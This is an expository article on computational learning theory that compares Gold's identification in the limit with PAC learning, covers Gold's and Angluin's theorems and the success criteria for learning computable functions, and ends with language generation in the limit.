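# Formal models of learning: PAC learning, identification in the limit, and the limits of each

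## What a formal model of learning must specify

Computational learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies what a procedure can learn from data and how much data it needs. It relies on formal models of learning, which define a learning problem and success at it precisely enough that a problem can be proved learnable or unlearnable. E. Mark Gold introduced one of the two best-known models, identification in the limit, in the 1960s to study how one could learn a language from examples of its sentences. Leslie Valiant introduced the other, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) places them in separate traditions, a nonstatistical one that goes back to Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and a statistical one associated with Valiant and Vladimir Vapnik. A problem can be learnable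 under one model and unlearnable under the other, so a claim that something is learnable has a definite meaning only when the model is specified.

### The informal idea and Mitchell's definition

In ordinary speech, a system learns if experience makes it better at something. Researchers' definitions do not quite agree, and the slides for the University of Minnesota Duluth's *Intro to Machine Learning* list several. In 1983, Herbert Simon described learning as enabling a system to do the same task, or similar ones, more effectively the next time. Marvin Minsky's 1985 definition, "making useful changes in our minds", does not mention experience. John McCarthy defined learning in 1968 as building or modifying representations of experience, without requiring any improvement. Course notes from McGill University's *Learning from Data* open with the remark that machine learning itself has no canonical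 definition.

Tom Mitchell gave the best-known definition of learning in 1997. A computer program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. Slides from Seoul National University's *Machine Learning* give the example of checkers, where T is playing the game, P is the percentage of games won, and E is practice games the program plays against itself.

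Mitchell's definition describes well what engineers want, but it is too loose to prove anything with. Suppose a checkers program wins 10 percent of its games before practice and 11 percent after a million practice games, and never improves further. By this definition it has learned, and so has a program that ends up winning every game, because the word "improves" specifies neither a level to reach nor a deadline. The definition also doesn't specify whether the program must improve against every opponent or only on average, or whether the practice games may come from an opponent who is trying to mislead the program.

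*Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, quotes Mitchell's definition of learning but gives examples of experience E, task T and performance measure P instead of defining them formally. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* restates the definition almost word for word, then lists choices left to the designer, including the type of experience, the function to learn and the way to represent it. A designer can make these choices case by case, but a proof that a problem is unlearnable has to cover every possible learner, so it needs a definition of what a learner is and what it would mean for one to fail. In *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, an early survey of Valiant's model, Kearns, Li and colleagues made the more practical complaint that researchers typically presented a learning algorithm with examples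 of its performance, and that without a precise definition of learnability it was hard to tell how widely the algorithm applied or to compare it with others.

### The five choices

Any formal model of learning must specify five things: what can be a target, how the data arrive, what counts as a learner, what the learner outputs, and what counts as success. In his 1967 abstract, Gold starts with the first two, a class of possible languages and a method of presenting information about an unknown one. He then notes that "Many definitions of learnability are possible" and picks one.

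The target is the language, function or concept that the learner is meant to learn. The concept class is the set of targets that the learner must be able to handle. The learner knows the class in advance but not which member is the target. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, each animal is a list of yes-or-no attributes (is a mammal, has claws, can fly), and the target is a rule that separates lions from everything else. Their class contains only rules that join attributes or their negations with "and", such as "is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs". With ten attributes, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 such rules that do not contradict themselves, since each attribute can appear, appear negated or be left out. There are 2<sup>1024</sup> ways (a 309-digit number) to sort the 1,024 describable animals into lions and non-lions. Choosing the class rules out nearly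 all of these before the learner sees any examples. That is why *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) describes the class as encoding everything one knows about the problem beforehand.

A model can take a very broad class, and much of the dispute over "universal" learners concerns how broad a class one learner can handle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes formal learning theory as seeking the best method for a given problem and set of goals, rather than a universal inductive method.

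A formal model of learning must specify how the learner receives data. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) introduces Gold's model as a game in which a teacher chooses a set of numbers and reveals its members one at a time. The teacher reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. After 14, it switches to the even numbers. The teacher never confirms a guess. In this game the learner receives a text, which is an infinite sequence that lists every member of the target set and nothing else, in any order and with repetitions allowed. An informant is an infinite sequence that lists every string (or number) and labels each by whether it belongs to the target, so the learner also sees negative examples. Neither involves chance, and the learner must cope with even the most difficult order the teacher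 could pick.

In Valiant's model the examples are drawn at random. A probability distribution assigns each possible example a probability from 0 to 1, and on a finite or listable set of examples these probabilities add up to 1. Independent sampling means that every draw comes from the same distribution and earlier draws don't influence later ones, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members. If an example has probability 1/100, then m independent draws all miss it with probability (99/100)<sup>m</sup>, which is about 37 percent for 100 draws and less than 1 percent for 500. Kearns and colleagues allow any distribution, unknown to the learner, as long as it stays the same over time. In the zoological example, the distribution reflects the actual population of lions, about half of which have manes and none of which have wings.

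A learner is a rule that takes any finite batch of data to a hypothesis, its current guess at the target. Some models require that a machine be able to carry out this rule, and others do not. A function, which pairs each input with an output, is computable if some program halts with the right output on every input. By the Church-Turing thesis, the choice of programming language does not affect which functions are computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list them all as program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on, and a program's place in the list is its index. Some functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1} have no program, because no list can contain all such functions. Given any list f<sub>0</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, ..., the function whose value at each n is 1 − f<sub>n</sub>(n) is not on the list, since it differs from each f<sub>n</sub> at n.

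*Identification by Computable Scientists*, a textbook chapter that calls its learners "scientists", says a computable learner can be viewed extensionally, as a function from finite data sequences to numbers that some program computes, or intensionally, as the program itself. The chapter officially adopts the extensional view, which treats two programs that always give the same guesses as one learner, however much their running times differ. Work on PAC learning often defines learners without mentioning programs. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One with a Non-PAC Consistent Learner in ZFC* (2026), for example, defines a learner as a sequence of maps. Shafer requires a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Kearns and colleagues also require the program, which may make random choices, to finish in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed polynomial in the size of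 the problem and the desired accuracy bounds its running time.

A formal model of learning must specify whether the learner can be any function or must be a computable one, because the strength of a theorem depends on this choice. Proving that no function learns a class is stronger than proving that no program does, since an uncomputable function might still learn it. For positive results, proving that a program learns the class is stronger, since a proof that a learning function exists may not provide a program to run.

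A formal model of learning must specify what the learner outputs, which might be a formula, a prediction about the next example, or an index. Gold's learners output an index, which *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a blueprint for a formalisation of the theory, describes as a natural number naming a program that computes a language. An index is a finite name for a language that may be infinite, but one language can have several indexes. For example, one program can test for even numbers by dividing by 2 and another by looking at the last digit. The model must therefore specify whether a learner that switches forever between two correct indexes has settled on an answer. It must also specify whether the learner may output a hypothesis outside the concept class. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis. Kearns and colleagues note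 that enlarging the class of targets makes learning harder in general, whereas enlarging the set of permitted outputs, with the targets held fixed, makes it easier.

Finally, a formal model must specify a success criterion, and even in practice this choice is less obvious than it looks. *Machine Learning Basics* discusses whether a system that transcribes speech or text should get credit only for entire sequences or also for parts of them. A theoretical model must also specify whether the hypothesis has to be exactly right or only nearly right, by when, and how reliably.

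An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that whether a learning method succeeds depends on the criterion of success. An ornithologist inspects ravens one by one to find out whether all are black. A bold method conjectures after the first black raven that they all are, and gives this up only if a raven of another colour appears. A skeptical method never goes beyond the evidence. If success means eventually reaching the right answer and keeping it, the bold method succeeds whatever colour the ravens turn out to be, although the ornithologist may never know that the current answer is final. The skeptical method fails by this criterion if all ravens are black, because it never gives an answer. If success instead means never asserting a falsehood, the skeptical method succeeds and the bold one fails, because its conjecture may be false.

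PAC learning uses a different criterion of success. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis with error at most ε, where error is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the distribution that produced the training examples. Success therefore depends on the distribution. For example, Kearns and colleagues remark that the rule "has claws" might be enough to pick out the lions if all the animals lived in a circus.

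### The order of the quantifiers

Once a model has made all five choices, its definition of a learnable class still has to put "there is" and "for every" in the right order. Compare:

- There is a learner that succeeds on every target in the class.
- For every target in the class, there is a learner that succeeds on it.

Suppose the class has two members, the even numbers and the odd numbers. A learner that always outputs "the even numbers" is right about the evens, and one that always outputs "the odd numbers" is right about the odds. The statement "for every target, there is a learner that succeeds on it" is therefore true, although neither learner looks at any data. The same argument works for any class whose members a learner can name, so a definition in this form would make every such class learnable. The statement "there is a learner that succeeds on every target" requires a single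 rule that works in both cases, such as guessing according to whether the first number is even or odd.

Serious definitions of learning fix the learner before the targets, so the same learner must handle all of them. In Shafer's definition, a Turing machine identifies a set of languages only if it identifies each language in the set. The definition in Kearns and colleagues requires one algorithm and one polynomial that work for every target, every distribution and every setting of ε and δ.

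The amount of data also has a place in this order. Kearns and colleagues fix the polynomial that limits the running time, and therefore the number of examples, before anyone picks the target or the distribution. In Shafer's definition, the corresponding quantity comes last. For each language and each sequence of examples, the guesses must eventually stop changing, but the number of examples this takes can vary from one sequence to another, with no upper limit.

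A proof that learning is impossible has to show that each learner fails on some target, and it will usually need different targets for different learners. No single target makes every learner fail, because a learner that always outputs that target is right about it.

### A running example

A small class of sets of numbers is enough to bring out the differences between the models. For each number n, let I<sub>n</sub> = {0, 1, ..., n} be the initial segment up to n, so that I<sub>0</sub> = {0} and I<sub>3</sub> = {0, 1, 2, 3}. Let N be the set of all the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... The class consists of every initial segment together with N:

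C = {I<sub>0</sub>, I<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>2</sub>, ...} ∪ {N}.

The initial segments are a standard example. *Language Learning from Texts*, a paper on the relative difficulty of learning problems, lists them under the name INIT among the most important natural classes. C consists of these segments and N. A one-line program can decide membership in any of these sets, and they form a chain, with each segment contained in the next and all of them contained in N. A learner that knows 0, 3 and 1 belong to the target can rule out I<sub>0</sub>, I<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>2</sub>, which leaves I<sub>3</sub>, every longer segment, and N. Whether C is learnable depends on the model.

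## Identification in the limit

In Gold's model, a learner succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and keeps it. It may take as long as it needs and make any finite number of wrong guesses first. Even under this lenient criterion, some very simple classes are unlearnable.

### Gold's definition

The learner reads a text, which lists only members of the target language, and guesses an index after each term. It identifies a language L from text if, on every text for L, its guesses eventually stay fixed on one index that names L. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class, and a class is identifiable from text if some learner identifies it.

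Identification from informant has the same definition, except that the data are labelled strings, such as (3, no), (0, yes), (4, yes), ... for the even numbers.

Gold also required the learner to be computable, and he considered two ways of naming a language. The learner could output a tester, a program that decides whether a given string is in the language, or a generator, a program that prints the language's members one after another (Johnson 2004, *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*). Anyone with a tester can build a generator by running the tester on every string in turn and printing the strings that pass. Gold's best-known negative result doesn't depend on the computability requirement or on how languages are named, because it holds for every function from data to guesses.

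### A learner for the finite sets

A learner that always guesses the set of numbers it has seen so far identifies the class of all finite, non-empty sets of numbers from text. If the target is {2, 5, 9} and the text begins 5, 5, 2, 5, 9, 2, the guesses are {5}, {5}, {2, 5}, {2, 5}, {2, 5, 9}, {2, 5, 9}, and the guess never changes after that. The same happens with any finite target, because every member appears somewhere in the text, and once all of them have appeared, there are no new numbers to change the guess.

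The learner can never confirm that it has finished. The six terms above also begin a text for {2, 5, 9, 40}, and a teacher with that target could repeat 9 a million times before showing 40. Every learner for this class has the same limitation. If one declared its correct guess final after some finite stretch of text, the teacher could then show a new number, and the declaration would have been false for the larger set. Inspecting the learner's program may not help, because, as Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle note, there may be no algorithm for determining whether and when a learner's guesses have converged.

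If the learner had to be right after a fixed number of sentences, n, even some classes of two languages would be unlearnable. Johnson gives the example of two languages that share a sentence. A text can repeat that sentence n times, and whichever language the learner then guesses, the rest of the text can come from the other.

### Learning by enumeration from an informant

With labelled data, one method works for every class that can be put in a list L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, L<sub>3</sub>, ... After each example, the learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose the target first appears on the list as L<sub>j</sub>. Each earlier language differs from the target on some string, and the informant eventually shows that string with its correct label, which rules the language out. Only finitely many languages come before L<sub>j</sub>, so all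 of them are eventually ruled out. The learner then guesses L<sub>j</sub> and never changes its guess, because L<sub>j</sub> agrees with every label.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that every countable class is identifiable from informant, though the learner need not be computable. A program can carry out the method if another program decides, for any i and x, whether x belongs to L<sub>i</sub>. Such a program exists for the primitive recursive languages, whose membership tests use only loops with a limit set before the loop starts. Gold showed that a computable learner can identify all of these languages from informant, but that no computable learner can identify every language whose membership a program can decide.

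Enumeration from text can fail even on tiny classes. If the list begins with N, the set of all numbers, the learner guesses N forever, because no positive example contradicts it. Reordering the list helps with some classes, but Gold's theorem shows that no method can learn others from text.

### Gold's theorem

No learner can identify from text a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. To prove this, let L = {a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>3</sub>, ...} be an infinite language in the class, and take any learner. An adversary builds a text in stages.

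1. The adversary shows a<sub>1</sub> over and over until the learner guesses {a<sub>1</sub>}. If that never happens, the learner has failed on {a<sub>1</sub>}, because a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, ... is a text for that set, and the proof is complete.
2. The adversary then shows a<sub>2</sub> over and over until the learner guesses {a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>}. If that never happens, the learner has failed on {a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>}, since the whole sequence is a text for it.
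3. The adversary goes on in the same way, adding a<sub>n</sub> at stage n and waiting for the guess {a<sub>1</sub>, ..., a<sub>n</sub>}.
4. If every stage ends, the sequence contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. On this text the learner guesses infinitely many different finite sets. It never settles on L, so it fails on L.

Either way, the learner fails on some language in the class. The proof requires only that a bad text exists for each learner. Johnson points out that describing an adversary who sees the learner's guesses is only a manner of speaking. The proof covers learners with perfect memory, learners that strongly prefer simple hypotheses, and learners that no program can implement.

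The regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They include every finite language and many infinite ones, so by the theorem no learner can identify the class from text. The same is true of the richer classes that linguists and computer scientists use, such as the context-free languages.

Gold also found an exception. If the adversary must use a primitive recursive function to produce the text, and the learner may output generators, then a computable learner identifies every language whose members a program can list. The learner enumerates the primitive recursive functions, finds the first whose values match the text so far, and outputs a program that prints that function's values. It identifies the language by learning the sequence that lists it. Gold's negative theorem therefore depends on texts whose order follows no rule from a list that the learner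 can search.

### The running example

The adversary's argument also shows that the class C from the previous section, which consists of N and the initial segments I<sub>n</sub> = {0, 1, ..., n}, is not identifiable from text. Gold's theorem as stated does not apply to C, because C leaves out most finite sets, such as {5}. The adversary shows 0 until the learner guesses I<sub>0</sub>, then 1 until it guesses I<sub>1</sub>, then 2 until it guesses I<sub>2</sub>, and so on. If some stage never ends, the learner fails on an initial segment, and if every stage ends, the learner changes its guess infinitely often on a text for N. Johnson states the general version, which requires only an infinite chain of languages, each properly contained in the next, together with their union.

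Removing N makes the class identifiable. A learner that guesses I<sub>m</sub>, where m is the largest number seen so far, identifies every initial segment because its guess is correct once the target's largest member appears. Adding N back makes the class unlearnable, although N alone is trivial to learn.

An informant also makes C identifiable, without removing anything from C. The learner guesses N until it sees a number labelled "no". From then on it guesses I<sub>k−1</sub>, where k is the smallest number labelled "no" so far. If the informant begins (7, yes), (20, no), (2, yes), (9, no), the guesses are N, I<sub>19</sub>, I<sub>19</sub>, I<sub>8</sub>. When the target is I<sub>n</sub>, the number n + 1 eventually appears with the label "no", and the guess is correct from then on. When the target is N, no number is labelled "no", so the learner keeps guessing N.

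### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a countable class of languages is identifiable from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L in the class is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a proper subset of L.

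Shafer proves both directions. Suppose first that every language L<sub>k</sub> on the list has a tell-tale T<sub>k</sub>. The learner guesses the first L<sub>k</sub> that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target eventually passes this test. If an earlier, wrong language L<sub>k</sub> passed it forever, the target would contain T<sub>k</sub> and lie properly inside L<sub>k</sub>, contradicting the definition of a tell-tale.

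For the other direction, suppose a learner identifies L. Then L has a locking sequence, a finite sequence of its members after which the learner guesses L and keeps that guess whatever further members of L it sees. Otherwise, one could always find more members of L that made the learner change its guess. Alternating these with the members of L in order would give a text for L on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The strings in a locking sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller language in the class contained them all, a text for it could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L forever.

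For a computable learner, each language L<sub>i</sub> must have a tell-tale, and a program must be able to list the tell-tale's members given i. The program needn't be able to determine when the list is complete.

The condition accounts for each result so far:

- In the class of finite sets, each set is its own tell-tale, because no proper subset of it contains all its members.
- Among the initial segments alone, {n} is a tell-tale for I<sub>n</sub>, because every segment that contains n contains all of I<sub>n</sub>.
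- In C, the set N has no tell-tale. Any finite set T of numbers has a largest member m, and I<sub>m</sub> contains T and is a proper subset of N. The same reasoning shows that the infinite language in Gold's theorem has no tell-tale.

The tell-tale condition also explains why informants are so powerful. An informant for L is in effect a text for a set of pairs, with (x, yes) for each member x and (x, no) for each non-member. No such set is a proper subset of another, because each contains exactly one pair for every x, so even the empty set serves as a tell-tale. Negative examples help because they let the learner refute a guess that is too large.

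### Extra guesses and extra information

In several papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers change one part of Gold's model and study which classes become identifiable. Part of the motivation was the discovery that generating new members of a language in the limit is possible far more often than identifying the language.

In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) let the learner give a list of k guesses at each step instead of one guess. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every list contains the target. Two guesses are enough for C, since the learner can guess N and I<sub>m</sub>, where m is the largest number seen so far. Two are also enough for Gold's class, since the learner can guess the infinite language and the set of strings seen so far. In general, k guesses suffice if and only if the class is the union of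 k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. For example, three guesses are needed for the class containing the set of all integers, every set that omits exactly one integer, and every set that omits exactly two. For some countable classes, no finite number of guesses is enough. Even when the learner succeeds, the result is limited because nothing reveals which guess on the list is right.

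Charikar and colleagues also replace the adversary's text with independent random draws from an unknown distribution whose possible outcomes are exactly the members of the target. If a class is identifiable with k guesses, some learner's probability of leaving the target off its list falls exponentially with the number of draws. If it isn't, no learner's error probability goes to zero for every such distribution. So random draws alone don't make a class like C learnable.

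In Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, the learner still makes one guess, but each string in the text comes with an annotation called a trace. Every language in the class has its own colouring, which assigns one of a few colours to every finite string. The trace of a string is the sequence of colours of its prefixes, from the empty string up to the whole string. For an alphabet of k symbols, every countable class of non-empty languages has colourings with at most k + 1 colours that make the class identifiable. Whenever one language lies properly inside another, these colourings give some string in the smaller language different traces under the two, so the learner can refute a guess that is too large without negative examples.

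The class C illustrates such a colouring. If the number n is written as a row of n strokes, the alphabet has one symbol and the theorem allows two colours. For I<sub>n</sub>, the number n is coloured red and everything else blue, and for N everything is coloured blue. A learner identifies C if it guesses N until it sees a red number n, and then guesses I<sub>n</sub>. The red mark nearly reveals the target. The theorem shows that very little annotation can be enough when whoever designs it knows the whole class and the target. It doesn't show that the right marks appear in comments in source code or the written-out reasoning steps in a language model's training data, which are among the motivations for the work.

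Charikar and colleagues describe earlier work by Peng and colleagues (2026) that used richer traces. The learner received the full sequence of states a machine passes through as it processes each string, including the contents of its memory, and could identify finite automata, pushdown automata and Turing machines. Those traces can be much longer than the strings.

The learner can also receive less information. Li and colleagues replace each positive example with an unordered pair of examples, exactly one of which belongs to the target, and don't reveal which one. Every member of the target must appear in some pair. If a class consists of two disjoint infinite sets, {a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, ...} and {b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, ...}, one positive example is enough to identify the target, but a learner given the pairs {a<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>1</sub>}, {a<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>},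 ... can never tell which set is the target, because every pair is consistent with both.

Pairs can be a better source than text when the data contain errors. One example is the class of sets that each contain every number except one. If a text may include a single wrong example, then 0, 1, 2, 3, ... is an acceptable text for every set in the class, and no learner can succeed. But every correct pair contains the missing number, because it is the only non-member. A learner can find it by counting, for each number, the pairs that don't contain that number, and this works despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

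### Functions, and learners that must be computable

Gold asked the same question about functions. The target is a function f from numbers to numbers, the data are its values f(0), f(1), f(2), ..., and the learner outputs programs as guesses. This setting resembles learning from an informant because the learner eventually sees the value at every input. Over-large guesses are therefore not a problem, and the difficulty comes from computability.

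There are countably many total computable functions (those that some program computes on every input), so enumeration identifies them all. The learner goes through a list of the programs that halt on every input and guesses the first one that agrees with the data. No program can do this, because no program can produce the list. The previous section showed how to take any list of functions and build a function that is not on it. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Recursive Functions* that if a program produced the list, the new function would be total and computable, so the list would be incomplete.

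That rules out one method, and Gold proved that no other computable method works either. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) gives a short proof similar to Putnam's earlier diagonal argument. Suppose a computable learner identifies every total computable function, and let σ be any finite sequence of values. Continuing σ with zeros forever or with ones forever gives two different total computable functions. The learner's guess after σ can't be correct for both, so the learner must later change its guess on at least one of them. Hence every finite sequence can be extended until the learner changes its guess. Because the learner is computable, a program can search for such an extension, add it to the sequence, and repeat. The program computes a total function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

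The proof relies on the learner being computable at only one step. If no program can carry out the learner, the search may not be computable either, and the function that defeats the learner may fall outside the class. No program can identify all total computable functions, but Zeugmann and Zilles report a result by Adleman and Blum that this problem is strictly easier, by the usual measure of unsolvability, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

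*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that a computable learner can identify every function that a Turing machine computes, even those that are undefined on some inputs, if each example includes a rough upper limit on the machine's running time. The learner sees an input x, the value f(x), and the limit b. The target's machine takes at most c × b steps on x, where the constant c depends on the machine and the learner doesn't know it.

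The time limit helps because without it a learner can never safely reject a program that hasn't answered yet, since the program might still halt. With the limit, the learner can work through pairs of a program and a constant, and discard a pair if the program hasn't returned f(x) within the time that the constant allows. It never discards the correct program paired with a large enough constant. This method also works when the learner knows a time limit for the whole class, so the functions computable in polynomial time are identifiable from inputs and outputs alone.

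Papazov and Flammarion make another change to Gold's model. The inputs may come from only part of the domain, and the final program has to be right only on that part. They also consider a learner that sees everything a Turing machine reads and writes and every movement it makes, but not its internal states. With either kind of data, their enumeration learner needs more than exponential time in the size of the target program. A good teacher cannot remove the difficulty, because in general no set of examples of polynomial total length guarantees a correct guess, even for functions computable in linear time and even when the learner watches the machine at work.

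### A ladder of success criteria

Changing the success criterion affects what is learnable as much as changing the data does. Each criterion in the table below is strictly more permissive than the one above it, so computable learners can learn more classes of functions under it.

| Criterion | What must happen on every target | Can one computable learner handle all total computable functions? |
|---|---|---|
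| Finite identification | The learner commits to a single program, which is correct | No |
| Identification in the limit | From some point on, the learner repeats one correct program | No |
| Identification with finitely many errors | From some point on, the learner repeats one program, which is wrong on at most finitely many inputs | No |
| Behaviourally correct identification | From some point on, every program is correct, but the programs may differ | No |
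| Behaviourally correct identification with finitely many errors | From some point on, every program is wrong on at most finitely many inputs, and the programs may differ | Yes |

Finite identification is the only criterion here that requires the learner to know when it has finished. A learner can identify the class of functions that are zero from some point on in the limit, by guessing that all further values are zero. It can't identify this class finitely, because if it commits after seeing n zeros, the next value may be 1. It can finitely identify the self-describing functions, whose value at 0 is the index of a program for the whole function, by reading that value and outputting it.

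Each of these two classes is thus identifiable in the limit, but Zeugmann and Zilles prove, following Barzdin, that no computable learner learns their union, even under the behaviourally correct criterion. Computable learners for two classes therefore can't always be combined into one that learns both.

Behaviourally correct identification lets the learner switch forever among programs that all compute the target. Kötzing separates it from identification in the limit with another artificial class, the functions f for which f(n) is itself a program for f at all but finitely many n. A learner that outputs the latest value it has seen is right from some point on, though its programs may keep changing. No computable learner can settle on a correct program for each function in this class.

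A learner that is free to keep changing programs can also repair errors. Suppose one learner settles on a program that is wrong on finitely many inputs. A second learner can take that program and overwrite its answers with the values seen so far. Once the data include every input where the original program is wrong, every patched program is correct, although each has a longer patch than the one before.

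Even a behaviourally correct learner cannot identify every total computable function. Given any finite sequence of values, an adversary can add zeros until the learner outputs a program that gives a value for some input not yet shown. This must happen eventually, because the sequence followed by zeros forever is a possible target. The adversary then gives that input a different value and starts again. The result is a total computable function on which the learner outputs infinitely many wrong programs.

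The answer is different for the last criterion in the table, which allows each hypothesis to contain finitely many errors. Under this criterion, a single computable learner succeeds on every total computable function, a result of the logician Leo Harrington that John Case and Carl Smith reported in 1983. In the construction Kötzing gives, the learner outputs a new program after seeing n values. On an input x, this program runs programs 0 to n for at most x steps on each of the inputs 0 to n − 1, looks for the first one that reproduces all the values seen, and returns that program's answer on x. If it finds none, it returns 0.

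To see why this works, let p be the first program on the list that computes the target. Once n is large enough, every program before p has either given a wrong value or failed to halt on some input below n, so none can pass the test. Program p passes when x is large enough to give it the time it needs. The learner's hypothesis can therefore be wrong on only finitely many inputs. The learner never has to decide whether a program halts, because the hypothesis runs the test, with more time for larger inputs.

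Harrington's learner must still mispredict the next value infinitely often on some total computable functions, although each of its late hypotheses is right on all but finitely many inputs. Kötzing proves that predicting the next value correctly from some point on is possible for exactly the same classes as behaviourally correct identification, which no computable learner achieves for all total computable functions. The mispredictions can continue because the number of errors, though finite for each late hypothesis, has no fixed bound and may grow from one hypothesis to the next, so each new hypothesis can be wrong about the next value.

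The claim that no computable learner can learn every computable function is therefore true under four of the criteria in the table and false under the fifth. It is also false under identification in the limit if the learner needn't be computable or if it receives time limits with its data.

### Gold's theorem and how children learn language

Gold hoped to model how children acquire a first language. Children hear many correct sentences, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are incorrect, so a text looks like a reasonable stand-in for their experience. Johnson reconstructs the argument that many cognitive scientists have drawn from the theorem:

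1. If nothing constrains which languages a child can hypothesise, then either children receive negative evidence or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such constraints must be innate.
3. Children don't receive negative evidence.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. Therefore children have innate constraints on language acquisition.

Gold's theorem is supposed to establish the first premise. Without constraints, the possible languages would include an infinite sequence of languages, each strictly contained in the next, together with their union, and no learner can identify such a class in the limit from text.

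Some well-known replies misread the theorem. The proof depends only on how the languages in the class relate to one another, but the anthropologist Terrence Deacon took the obstacle to be the complicated structure of grammatical rules. Any single language, however complicated, is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. The theorem covers every function from sentences heard to guesses. That includes a child who prefers simple hypotheses or treats the absence of an expected sentence as indirect negative evidence, two strategies that others have suggested children could use. The proof also applies when children hear sentences in a context, with intonation and gestures, because the "strings" in Gold's model can include a description of that context.

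Johnson's own objection concerns the word "learnable". In the theorem it means identifiable in the limit. In the fourth premise it must mean something closer to acquirable, which Johnson characterises roughly as follows: almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment for the language, acquires that language or something sufficiently similar between the ages of one and five. The two notions differ in several ways:

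- Identification has no deadline, whereas children finish within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate of about 4.3 million sentences.
- Identification must succeed on every text, however strange or repetitive, whereas acquisition must succeed only in normal environments.
- Identification requires exactly the target language, whereas a child may end up with a close neighbour.
- Identification requires only that some successful learner exists, whereas acquisition requires that normal children succeed.

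Neither notion implies the other, so the argument has a problem on either reading of "learnable". If it means acquirable, the fourth premise is plainly true, but Gold's theorem does not support the first. If it means identifiable, the theorem supports the first premise, but there is no evidence for the fourth, because nobody has shown that children would succeed on every possible text. Johnson compares the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any calculator can prove about arithmetic but does not affect people who use calculators.

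The objection succeeds against the argument as it stands. Gold's exception supports it, because the impossibility disappears when a primitive recursive function has to produce the text. But perverse orderings of sentences don't fully explain the theorem. Random draws don't make unidentifiable classes identifiable if the learner has to cope with every distribution over the target's sentences. A defender of unconstrained learning would have to say what is special about the sentences children actually hear, and show that it is enough to make learning possible.

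Even if the first premise is true, it is far from establishing an innate grammar. Johnson notes that Gold's model does not include innateness, so the second premise needs separate evidence. The theorem also does not specify what the constraint would be. Removing one set from C makes it identifiable, so a restriction on the class of possible languages can restore learnability without being anything like a system of grammatical rules.

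## Generating new strings without identifying the language

Gold's learner has to identify the target language, whereas a speaker or a language model only has to produce new sentences that belong to it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's data but gave the learner this easier task. Unlike identification, it can be achieved for every countable class of infinite languages.

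### The model and the theorem

The concept class is a list L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, L<sub>3</sub>, ... of infinite languages (a finite language would run out of new strings). An adversary picks a target K from the list and presents a text for it. After each string, the learner, now called a generator, outputs a string. It generates from K in the limit if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the text. The generator gets no feedback on its outputs. It can test whether a string belongs to any given L<sub>i</sub>, but it can't test membership in K directly, because it isn't told which language on the list is K.

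Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm generates in the limit from every language in every countable collection of infinite languages. The theorem covers the infinite regular and context-free languages, although no learner can identify either class from text.

Two simpler strategies fail. A generator that works by enumeration can get stuck on a language that properly contains K, just as an identifying learner can. A generator could instead output only strings that belong to every consistent language, a set called the closure of the data. Every string in the closure belongs to K, but the closure may contain nothing new. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each language is an arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of stray numbers. Any sample might consist entirely of strays, so its closure is the sample itself. A generator can still succeed by outputting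 j + (j − i), where i < j are the two largest numbers seen, because i and j eventually both come from the progression.

The general algorithm does the following at step t:

1. It considers only L<sub>1</sub>, ..., L<sub>t</sub> and discards every language that lacks a string seen so far.
2. It marks a surviving language as critical if every survivor earlier on the list contains it. The critical languages form a nested chain, each inside the one before.
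3. It outputs the first unseen string of the last language in the chain.

To see why this works, let K be L<sub>z</sub>. If an earlier language doesn't contain all of K, a string missing from that language eventually appears in the text, and the algorithm discards the language. After finitely many steps, every remaining language before L<sub>z</sub> contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. Once t has also reached z, the last language in the chain is either K or a subset of K, so its unseen strings are valid even though the algorithm never identifies which language in the chain is K.

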